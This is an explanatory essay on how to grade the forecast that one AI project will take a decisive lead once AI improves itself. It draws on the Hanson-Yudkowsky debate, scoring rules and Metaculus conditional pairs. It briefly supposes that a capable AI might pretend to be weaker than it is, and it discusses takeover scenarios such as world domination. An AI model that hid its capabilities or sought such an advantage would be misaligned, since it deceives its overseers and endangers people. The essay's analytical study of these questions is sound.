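# Refuted and untriggered premises: how to score forecasts that one AI project will pull ahead once AI improves itself

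## The forecast of a decisive lead and the premises it rests on

Some researchers forecast that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, one AI project will pull far ahead of all the others. No project has done so yet, and the leading developers remain close rivals. It is hard to say whether this counts against the forecast, because the forecast is conditional. It applies only after its trigger, the start of self-improvement, and observers disagree about whether that has occurred.

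### The 2008 debate

The best-known argument over this forecast took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated it again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to the forum LessWrong. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an e-book from the institute, collects the whole exchange.

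Yudkowsky expected a jump that was both fast and local. Within weeks or even hours, a single system would go from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else in existence, while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. Hanson agreed that machines would do a growing share of the world's thinking and that economic growth had sped up abruptly a few times in history, but he doubted that the jump would be local. He thought improvements come from many places and spread through trade and imitation, so a large part of the economy advances together. The 2011 motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson argued against it, though he said Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody ought to be working on it.

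### Three terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement speeds up the next. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the phrase more narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and he explained the effect with a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same sum every year, so her total return is y = m·t. If she buys more bonds with the interest, her gains grow with what she already holds, so dy/dt = m·y and the growth is exponential. Although Yudkowsky did not think that equations like these could predict the course of a real AI, he concluded from them that a system feeding on its own output should either peter out or explode, with very little room in between. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away at 0.9994 new neutrons per neutron and grows at 1.0006. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets faster only once,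 perhaps by half. An AI that does useful work on AI therefore meets the definition only if its gains produce further gains.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, measures its speed in calendar time. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and gradualist, measures speed by economic output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that in his version of slow takeoff, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (It now takes about 25 years to double.) The same takeoff can be classified differently on the two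 scales. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the self-improvement process lasted two years. Bostrom would call that moderate, while Christiano might well call it fast if economic growth had barely changed beforehand.

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides one depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Extreme capability doesn't guarantee such an advantage either. KatjaGrace (2014) notes in the reading guide *Superintelligence 7* that copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity but be controlled by many different owners, none of whom would dominate the others.

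### Five premises

The forecast rests on five premises. The list is a reconstruction, since the forecast's original proponents did not set out their argument in these steps. Bostrom also held some of the premises more loosely than Yudkowsky did.

1. A small team with a key insight can build an AI that is able to start improving itself.
2. AI changes the economy little before that happens.
3. Recursive self-improvement begins.
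4. From then on, the leader gains faster than rivals can copy.
5. The resulting gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his picture of premise 1. A programming team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published science, and works in private until its AI can reprogram itself. Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never displaced much, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a head start on the big ideas helps little. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to a weak loop, in which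 the team's output did too little to raise its own abilities. Bostrom was less definite about how large the project would be. In KatjaGrace's summary, he thought a small team might be enough if most of the needed insights were already in the open literature and only the last pieces were missing.

Premise 2 has two versions, and evidence about the economy bears on them differently. In one, the technology itself arrives suddenly. Yudkowsky compares it to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse bomb of the same kind before it, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans. In the other, the technology improves steadily but its effects don't show up in the economy. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road until long after the cars work, and a capable AI with plans of its own may pretend to be weaker than it is. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady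 progress can look abrupt with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognizable. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that companies looking for profit will put the mediocre kind to work, so the economy should show signs of the change in advance.

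Premise 3 is the forecast's trigger. Bostrom described a "crossover", the point after which a system's further progress comes mainly from its own work rather than from the people around it. *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is technically a feedback loop, but it is too weak to notice. The loop can have any strength from there upward, which is one reason people looking at the same laboratory can disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

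Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their time on premise 4. If two projects improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead, the gap in capability between them depends on how fast they improve. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the same three months amount to thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. This is why Bostrom thought that a project that starts its takeoff only slightly late could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Copying narrows the gap by shortening the delay. If a rival needs only a week to copy each advance, the leader is only twice as capable, even when capability doubles every week.

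So the premise depends on how quickly improvements spread between projects. The AI projects of 2008 differed so much in design that a change to one system's code was useless to another, and Yudkowsky wrote that if the field still looked like that at takeoff, improvements would "stay put, not spread". Hanson thought history suggested otherwise. By his account, roughly half of farming's expansion came from the first farmers taking over land and half from their neighbors copying them, and the region around Edinburgh gained something by starting the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He thought that information had come to leak more easily over time, partly because competitors share more standards, and that this should keep the winners of the next transition closer to their competitors. Both men were extrapolating from how knowledge had moved in the cases they knew.

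Premise 5 is needed to get from a large lead to world domination. Christiano, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A commenter thought this estimate too high because a project could target a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, without outproducing all of it. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. Hanson remarked that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

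### Refuted, untriggered and partly tested

An everyday forecast with the same structure is "if the dam breaks, the village floods". Suppose the dam has held, and the forecaster had given three reasons: the river behind the dam would stand at ten meters by spring, a breach would release the water all at once, and the valley would carry it to the houses rather than into the marsh.

Spring comes and the gauge reads four meters. The premise about the river is refuted: its test has taken place and gone against it. The premise about the breach is untriggered, since it describes what happens after the dam fails and nobody can test it directly while the dam stands. The premise about the valley is partly tested. Engineers opened a sluice in March, and the water did run toward the village, but a sluice releases far less water than a broken dam, and a flood might take another course. (A premise can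 of course also pass its test outright. Those cause no dispute.)

A villager deciding whether to move house needs a separate answer for each part of the forecast. A single verdict of "wrong" would be unfair to the forecaster, because the dam never broke, and would discard what the sluice showed about the valley. "Too early to say" would be too lenient, because she told the village to expect ten meters of water and there were four.

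The AI forecast has the same mixture. Premises 1 and 2 are about the years before the trigger, so they can be tested before it occurs. Premises 4 and 5 are about the years after, though some of the factors behind them, such as how quickly rivals copy one another, are already at work under conditions that may not last.

The conclusion also depends on some premises more than others, which a single verdict on the whole forecast hides. Premises 1 and 2 could both be false and the conclusion still true, since a giant company might reach self-improvement after a decade of economic upheaval and then pull ahead of everyone else. But if premise 4 were false, and rivals could copy as fast as the leader advanced, the predicted lead would never develop. Yudkowsky based most of the premises on the same picture of how intelligence works, so a mistake about the years before the trigger may be a reason to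 trust him less about the years after it. How strong a reason it is is a separate question from whether premise 4 is true.

A forecast with many parts is less likely to come true than any one of its parts. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. If the set fails, that alone does not show which premise failed.

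Yudkowsky himself allowed that his view could be right or wrong by degrees. In 2008 he listed several courses that AI might take and said how each would reflect on him. In one, programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to the level of an average human while it is still unable to improve itself. He called this permitted but unlikely, and said it would count against him "to some degree". His analysis ruled out the same AI continuing to rise smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion.

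*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate topic by topic, some fifteen years later, and covers only claims on which strong evidence had arrived. It concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, but that the result could be anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each topic gets. One commenter agreed that a few of the questions were nearly settled but would have postponed judgment on most of the others.

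## How scoring rules treat a forecast whose condition has not occurred

Anyone who grades the forecast of a decisive lead before the trigger has occurred must decide how to score its claims about what happens afterward. One option is to count those claims as true unless the trigger occurs and they turn out to be false. This follows the rule in elementary logic that any sentence of the form "if B then A" is true whenever B is false.

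### The material conditional

Logicians call their version of "if B then A" the material conditional. It is false only when B happens and A does not, so it is true whenever B does not happen. This convention is useful in mathematics, where it allows "if a number is divisible by four, it is even" to hold for seven as well as for eight.

Counting a conditional forecast as true whenever its condition has not occurred is a bad way to grade forecasts. While a dam stands, this rule counts both "if the dam breaks, the village floods" and "if the dam breaks, the village stays dry" as true. Forecasters who contradict each other all get full marks, and anyone can get a perfect record by attaching wild predictions to events that never happen.

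Replacing true and false with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If B is the trigger and A is a decisive lead, the probability of the material conditional is 1 − P(B and not A). Suppose a forecaster gives the trigger a 10 percent chance and thinks a decisive lead would follow it 30 percent of the time. The chance of a trigger without a lead is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 percent, so the material conditional is 93 percent probable, even though she thinks the trigger probably wouldn't produce a lead. Her opinion about what follows the trigger is the conditional probability, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is 30 percent. The 63-point difference comes entirely from her doubt that the trigger will occur.

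### Called-off bets

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who defined probabilities by the bets a person would accept, found a wager that isolates this number. It is the called-off bet, a bet on A given B in which everyone gets their stakes back if B does not happen. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, write the buyer's gain as c·I_B[I_A − P(A|B)], where I_B is 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise, I_A does the same for A, P(A|B) is the price of each dollar of payout, and c is the payout in dollars. If B is the trigger and A is a lead, someone who buys a one-dollar bet for 30 cents gains 70 cents if the trigger comes and a lead follows, loses 30 cents if the trigger comes without a lead, and gets her 30 cents back if the trigger never comes.

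The fair price of a called-off bet must be the conditional probability, because the bet can be built from two ordinary ones. Suppose the forecaster gives 20 percent to the trigger and 6 percent to a trigger followed by a lead. By her odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if both happen costs 6 cents, and a ticket that pays 30 cents if there is no trigger costs 24 cents. Together they cost 30 cents and pay exactly what the called-off bet pays, including the 30-cent refund if there is no trigger. If she priced the called-off bet at 40 cents, the second ticket would have to pay 40 cents, and the pair would cost 38 cents. An opponent could then sell her the called-off bet, buy the two tickets from her, and keep 2 cents whatever happened. De Finetti proved the general result, and *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) extends it to infinite collections of such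 bets.

De Finetti was uneasy about using bets to find out what people believe. The opponent chooses whether to buy or sell, and how much, so a forecaster may shade her prices according to what she thinks he believes. He therefore proposed a penalty that involves no opponent:

I_B(p − a)²

In this formula, p is the forecaster's probability for A given B, and a is 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. Without the factor I_B, the formula is the Brier score, the usual squared penalty for a yes-or-no forecast. The full formula gives the following penalties for the forecast of a decisive lead.

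| What happens | Penalty for saying 90 percent | Penalty for saying 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, then a lead | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Trigger, but no lead | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| No trigger | 0 | 0 |

If the condition does not occur, every forecaster gets a penalty of zero, so the scores do not separate them. Zero is also the best possible penalty. This does no harm when forecasters answer the same question, because they all receive it. But a pundit who only forecast what would follow improbable events would build up a nearly perfect record over a career. The material conditional has the same flaw, since it counts as true whenever its condition is false. Graders can avoid the problem by leaving called-off forecasts out of the average instead of counting them as zeros.

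The conditional penalty is proper, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score, but the incentive can be very weak when the trigger is unlikely. Someone who believes 90 percent and reports 30 percent adds 0.36 to her expected penalty if the trigger comes. Schervish and colleagues point out that the overall expected score is this conditional figure multiplied by P(B), the probability of the trigger. If she gives the trigger a 2 percent chance, the false report adds only 0.0072 to her expected penalty, and if she is certain the trigger won't come, it adds nothing. The rule therefore can't do much to encourage careful thought about remote triggers.

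### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has used called-off scoring since 2023. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that links a "parent" question to a "child" question. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves yes and one if it resolves no. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus scores only the probability for the outcome that occurred and annuls the other.

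In Metaculus's example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5 percent of the market by March 2024, and the child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave Alphabet's fall a 56 percent chance if Bing reached 5 percent and a 44 percent chance if it did not. If Bing does not reach 5 percent and Alphabet falls anyway, Metaculus ignores the 56 percent forecast and scores the 44 percent forecast like any other forecast of an event that happened. Under the Brier score, the penalty would be (0.44 − 1)², or about 0.31.

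Asking for both branches helps because one of them always gets a score. Someone who forecasts a decisive lead after self-improvement would also have to say how likely a lead is without it, and that second forecast would be scored if self-improvement did not occur. A good score on it would show that she understood ordinary competition between AI companies, but her main forecast describes a different situation.

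Metaculus also wrote a conditional pair with an AI trigger, asking whether the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines reached parity with human intelligence by 2040. Parity in 2041 would annul the "yes" branch, as would no parity at all. Forecasters can build a record faster on nearer triggers. For Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to December 2024, the organizers planned about 60 conditional questions and asked forecasters to predict both branches of each. Such a record shows how well someone handles conditionals in general, but it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to a trigger without precedent.

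Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warn against reading the gap between the two branches as the effect of the trigger. They give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if she is convinced that mandates save lives.

The AI project most likely to start improving itself may be one that is already far ahead. Self-improvement would then tend to coincide with a lead even if it did nothing to widen it, and the forecaster would earn a good conditional score even if premise 4, that the leader gains faster than rivals can copy, were false.

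### Scoring the date of the trigger

Forecasters often say when they expect the trigger as well as what will follow it, and the date can be graded even if the trigger never comes. The logarithmic score makes it easy to keep the two claims apart. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring by a mathematician at the University of York, calls it "the only score which respects conditional probability". Because P(A and B) equals P(B) × P(A given B), taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

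log P(A and B) = log P(B) + log P(A given B)

Suppose a model of AI progress gives a 60 percent chance that the trigger occurs by a set date, and a 90 percent chance that one project gains a decisive lead if it does. If both happen, the model's logarithmic penalty is 0.51 for the trigger forecast plus 0.11 for the conditional forecast. The total, 0.62, equals the penalty for the 54 percent chance that the model gave to both events happening. Squared penalties don't add up this way. They would be 0.16 and 0.01 for the separate forecasts but 0.21 for the combined one.

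If the date passes without a trigger, the part of the score for the conditional drops out, as in a called-off bet, and only the part for the trigger remains. M gave 40 percent to "no trigger by this date" and receives a penalty of 0.92, while N gave it 80 percent and receives a penalty of 0.22.

A forecast that spreads probability over many dates can also be graded before the event happens. The data are then right-censored, meaning that graders know only that the event lies in the future. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out which scores remain sound for weather and flood forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time s, and let τ be the time of grading. If the event has already happened, the logarithmic penalty depends on how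 much probability the forecaster put on the time it happened. If it hasn't, the penalty is −ln(1 − F(τ)), which gives M's 0.92.

A second score they recommend uses the path of the forecast as well as its final value. At every moment up to τ, it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome so far (1 if the event has happened, 0 if it hasn't), then adds up these errors over time. If a forecaster's probability for the trigger climbed steadily from zero to 60 percent over ten years and the trigger never occurred in that time, her total error would be 1.2 years. If her probability climbed only to 20 percent, the total would be about 0.13 years.

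Taggart and colleagues show with a simulation that grading only the events that have occurred ranks forecasters wrongly. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, which lasted six months on average, and invented several forecasters, one of whom was the best by construction. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the forecaster who predicted early failure beat the best one, with an average error of 0.24 against 0.32. That method rewards forecasting as though every product were sure to fail before the grading date. With a sound score that included the products still working at six months, the best forecaster came out ahead, at 0.23 against 0.28. Similarly, grading only the AI milestones that have arrived would favor people who expected everything early.

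The method also works for events that may never happen, because F need not reach 100 percent. But it can't grade every kind of statement. "There is an even chance of the trigger by 2030" gives a median, and a grader can begin to penalize it once 2030 has passed. An expected date, meaning an average over all possible dates, can't be fairly graded before the trigger occurs, because it depends on how the forecaster spread her probability over future years. Two forecasters can agree about every year up to the present and have very different averages.

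A grade given before the event is also provisional. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at six months, but worse at twelve. The method assumes a fixed cutoff, so it does not justify waiting for a convenient moment to grade. A single case in which the event does not occur is also little evidence of skill. When Taggart and colleagues compared two real flood forecasting systems, the river stayed below the minor flood level for the full seven days in over 81 percent of cases. They could still tell the systems apart because they had forecasts from 665 different times, whereas recursive self-improvement starts at most once.

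### When a missing trigger counts against the conditional

If the trigger does not occur, the called-off score is zero for both M's 90 percent and N's 30 percent. An observer may still have good reason to trust the 90 percent less than before, because M gave it together with an early date for the trigger, and that date has passed.

Start with equal belief in the two models, or odds of 1:1. M gave the absence of a trigger a probability of 0.4 and N gave it 0.8, so the odds move to 0.4:0.8, which is 1:2. Belief in M falls from one half to one third. (The logarithmic penalties already contain this result. They differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.)

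Suppose both models are certain the trigger will eventually occur, so they still give it the same probability once the date has passed. At the outset, the probability of a lead given a trigger is the simple average of M's 90 percent and N's 30 percent, which is 60 percent. After the date passes without a trigger, M has a weight of one third and N two thirds, so the probability falls to 50 percent, even though nobody has observed what happens after a trigger.

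The observer can't avoid this drop if she would have counted an early trigger in M's favor. A trigger by the date would have moved the odds to 0.6:0.2, raising M's weight to three quarters and the probability of a lead to 75 percent. She gave an early trigger a 40 percent chance overall, so her 60 percent is the weighted average of the two possible results, 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50. Since a trigger would have raised her probability above 60 percent, its absence has to lower it.

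How far the estimate moves depends on what M claimed about timing. In every row of the table, N gives a 20 percent chance of a trigger by the date, and the chance of a lead given a trigger is 90 percent for M and 30 percent for N.

| M's chance of a trigger by the date | Odds of M to N after no trigger | Belief in M | Chance of a lead given a later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.05 : 0.8 | 6 percent | 34 percent |
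| 60 percent | 0.4 : 0.8 | 33 percent | 50 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.8 : 0.8 | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.95 : 0.8 | 54 percent | 63 percent |

If M made no early timing claim and gave the trigger the same 20 percent probability as N, the trigger's absence favors neither. If M predicted a later trigger than N did, the absence slightly favors M.

A late trigger could undo part of the damage. Suppose that, instead of agreeing after the first period, M gives a 60 percent chance of a trigger in a second period of the same length and N gives 20 percent. A trigger in that period would then move the odds of M against N from 1:2 to 3:2 and put the chance of a lead at 66 percent. This is less than the 75 percent that an early trigger would have justified, but more than the observer's initial 60 percent.

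The whole effect also depends on a link between the two claims. A forecaster might take her date from the falling price of computer chips and her 90 percent from a theory of how slowly software companies copy one another. If the date turns out to be wrong, she should reconsider her view of chips, but she has no reason to change her theory of copying, which is compatible with any date. In M the two claims are fully linked, and most real forecasters are somewhere between these two cases.

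The missing trigger is therefore evidence about premise 4 only to the extent that the people who held it also expected self-improvement early, and for the same reasons. Observations other than a missed date can be used in the same way, as in Paul Christiano's argument from the revenue that AI earns before takeoff. In every case the critic needs to say how probable the observation was under each model. If it was equally probable under both, it can't change the odds, even if it looks damaging.

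### Questions that may never resolve

Some researchers have tried to grade forecasters without outcomes, by comparing them with one another. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues propose, an organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and rewards each person for being close to the other group's median forecast. The idea is that someone who expects the other group to work carefully can best predict its answer by working carefully herself.

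A forecaster could also predict the others' answer by being lazy in the same way as they are. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. Guessing zero takes no effort, 100 million comes from a quick search, and 500 million comes from serious modeling. If all three give the same one of these numbers, they win, and none of them gains by changing answers alone. The lazy solutions disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the work, and if everyone expects careful people to arrive at the same answer.

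Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that had answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. A second competed to match a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The typical errors of the first two groups were practically the same, and both did better than the controls. On a measure that covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

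The result shows that people paid to match good forecasters can be about as accurate as people paid to predict the actual outcome. It covers only questions that resolved within four weeks, in fields where the panel had earned its reputation, and no one has a record of forecasting takeoffs. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions of this sort, though as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They describe it as a test of skill at predicting other forecasters' judgments.

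Reciprocal scoring is one of a family of methods called peer prediction. Other methods in the family aim to elicit honest answers. In one that Karger and colleagues describe, respondents answer a multiple-choice question and then predict how everyone else will answer. Each person's score depends on how accurately the people who chose the same answer predicted the responses. Under certain assumptions, respondents do best by choosing the answer they really believe, though those answers may all be wrong.

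Reciprocal scoring depends on careful people arriving at the same answer, which is its weak point for the forecast of a decisive lead. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years without agreeing. In the formal model by Karger and colleagues, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, and her best report is the weighted average of her own estimate and the average she expects from them. They assume that everybody draws unbiased information about the same fact, so her own estimate is also her best guess of what the others will say. That assumption fails when she knows that the other panel disagrees with her. If she believes 90 percent, expects the others to average 30 percent, and cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth, she will report 45 percent.

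## The case that the forecast is still untested

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think their theory should be treated like a conditional bet whose condition has not been met. They say the theory describes what happens once AI can improve itself. Since AI has not reached that point, they argue, nothing AI companies have done since 2008 has tested it.

### Calm below the threshold

One LessWrong commenter wrote that people in these debates expected sudden change only once AI became competent enough to do AI research and improve itself. The commenter was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but said most of the old dispute had not been about that, and knew of nobody who had made especially strong predictions about it.

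This view depends on a threshold. Suppose every result from human researchers allows AI to add r further results, and each of those allows r more. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. When r is 0.1, AI adds about 11 percent to what the researchers would have achieved alone, and when r is 0.5, it doubles their output. The threshold is r = 1, where the series stops converging and progress continues even if the researchers stop working. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile works the same way. Extra output of 11 percent year after year is what the theory predicts for AI below the threshold, so it is little evidence about AI above it.

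Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, gave a reason in 2023 for expecting such a threshold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, but Byrnes thinks its essence is the ability to figure out how to do new things, rather than already knowing how to do many things. He thought large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, worked mostly by recombining concepts that people already had. In his view, they had only a slight ability to invent new concepts or fix contradictions in their beliefs, and he suspected that a model left to do this in an endless loop would soon go wrong. He expected a future system to do it well enough to keep going, somewhat as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. Byrnes found it plausible that widespread knowledge of how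 to build such a system would precede runaway superintelligence by only a couple of years or less, though he admitted this was "not based on much".

### Conservation of energy and the half-life of tritium

Byrnes was replying to Christiano, who had calculated how far AI's revenue should shift belief between fast and slow takeoff. The calculation required a probability for that revenue under each view, and Christiano gave fast takeoff a very vague prediction. Byrnes objected that fast takeoff makes no prediction about revenue at all.

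Byrnes compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to read the law as predicting a half-life between a femtosecond and the age of the universe, and then mark it down for vagueness. A physicist can use conservation of energy to find the total energy of the decay products, but she needs her other beliefs about nuclear physics to find the half-life. Byrnes made the same distinction between a single belief and the worldview it belongs to. If asked what AI would earn, he would look at what current systems can do and how large their markets are, and his belief in fast takeoff would not affect his answer.

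Suppose an observer gives fast takeoff a 60 percent chance, and then AI earns a lot of money before takeoff. If she thought such earnings were equally likely under fast and slow takeoff, she stays at 60 percent, even if her own revenue forecast was badly wrong. If she gave large earnings a 10 percent chance under fast takeoff and a 50 percent chance under slow takeoff, the odds of fast to slow move from 0.6:0.4 to 0.06:0.20, and her probability of fast takeoff falls to 23 percent. Byrnes claims that large earnings before takeoff are equally likely in both cases.

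His claim depends on his view that LLMs were not an early form of AGI. He therefore counted their revenue as coming from some other kind of software. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum comments, Byrnes later described himself as someone who doesn't think LLMs will scale to AGI. Anyone who thinks LLMs are on the path to AGI has much less reason to set LLM revenue aside.

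Christiano replied that takeoff speed, unlike tritium, is tied to the present. He argued that if ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff, and AGI would then matter much less to people trying to reduce AI risk. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that ordinary AI will not transform the world first. Byrnes answered "Fair enough". He did expect that nothing resembling today's LLMs would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but he thought there was little evidence either way. LLMs could become as important as the internet or the printing press and then level off without contradicting his picture of AGI.

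The analogy only partly holds up against this reply. Byrnes defines a fast takeoff as less than two years between common knowledge of how AGI algorithms can work and the "singularity", the point at which AI changes everything. This definition doesn't restrict what happens to the economy before that period. Christiano's definition does limit how much earlier AI can affect the economy, so evidence that AI is approaching that limit counts against a fast takeoff. Premise 2 in the forecast of a decisive lead, that AI changes the economy little before self-improvement, sets the same kind of limit.

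Christiano could think of one realistic view that implies a fast takeoff but has no implications for existing systems. On this view, AGI will arrive so soon, perhaps within ten years, that ordinary AI won't have time to become large. But that is a claim about dates, which graders can score without waiting for the trigger.

### Village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky has conceded an error about how AI would progress through the range of human intelligence. In 2008 he used a chart that places a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee much farther away. He reasoned that any two people's brains have nearly the same design, so Einstein's might differ from the idiot's only by minor adjustments. Many readers concluded that an AI would pass Einstein almost immediately after reaching the idiot's level.

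In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said that the crossing was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He also said that he had won a bet on the matter against peers who disagreed with him.

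Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reposted this exchange in his short-form posts on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being "super wrong". Adam Scholl, another LessWrong user, objected that the 2008 essay had made a different point, that we can learn little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences between the minds we know. Shlegeris accepted this and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and said he had not been talking about the space above Einstein.

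Others in the thread defended the chart more firmly than Yudkowsky did. Thane Ruthenis argued that LLMs are a special case. They reached a roughly human level quickly because they learn from human-written text, then slowed down because data for imitating a smart person is much harder to assemble than data for imitating an average one. The original scenario assumed a single training process that would go from nothing to superintelligence without a pause, and Ruthenis still expected the chart to come true once real AGI existed. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that there had been any slowdown, because measures such as the length of tasks AI can complete had continued to rise at least as steeply as before.

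Narrower programs took years to cross the human range too. A LessWrong commenter who largely sided with Yudkowsky's institute estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to go from comparable with human players to far beyond them, and that Go programs took about eight. The commenter's figure for recognizing a dog in a photograph was about five years, from 2012 to 2017. These figures are relevant to the chart's argument that the crossing would be short because human brains are similar, since that argument did not mention self-improvement. Because none of these programs was improving itself, the figures don't bear on premise 4, the claim that the leader then gains faster than rivals can copy.

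How long AI takes to pass through the human range affects what else one should expect. A participant in Shlegeris's thread who had once worked at Yudkowsky's institute recalled a much stronger claim from those years, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The participant thought many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. With several years of roughly human-level AI, people have time to study such systems and use them before anything stronger exists.

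### Whether takeoff has started

After Yudkowsky's concession, Scholl asked what evidence from the previous eight years could have changed anyone's mind about the speed of takeoff. He used Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. No four-year doubling had occurred, and Scholl could see no effect of AI on world output. He argued that takeoff in this sense had not begun, so people had had little chance to learn whether it would be slow.

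Another commenter replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modeled. People used to think of takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, companies had built programs that are not AGI but have abilities most people would once have thought required it. These programs beat most humans in some fields, fall short in others, and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive.

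The reply was that the new conditions make little difference to Christiano's argument, which was largely about society. He had written that before AI can double the economy in a year, weaker AI will make it grow by perhaps 50 percent a year, and that years will probably pass between the two. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. AI had not transformed the world in this way by 2025, so if takeoff had begun, it was the kind that Christiano would call fast.

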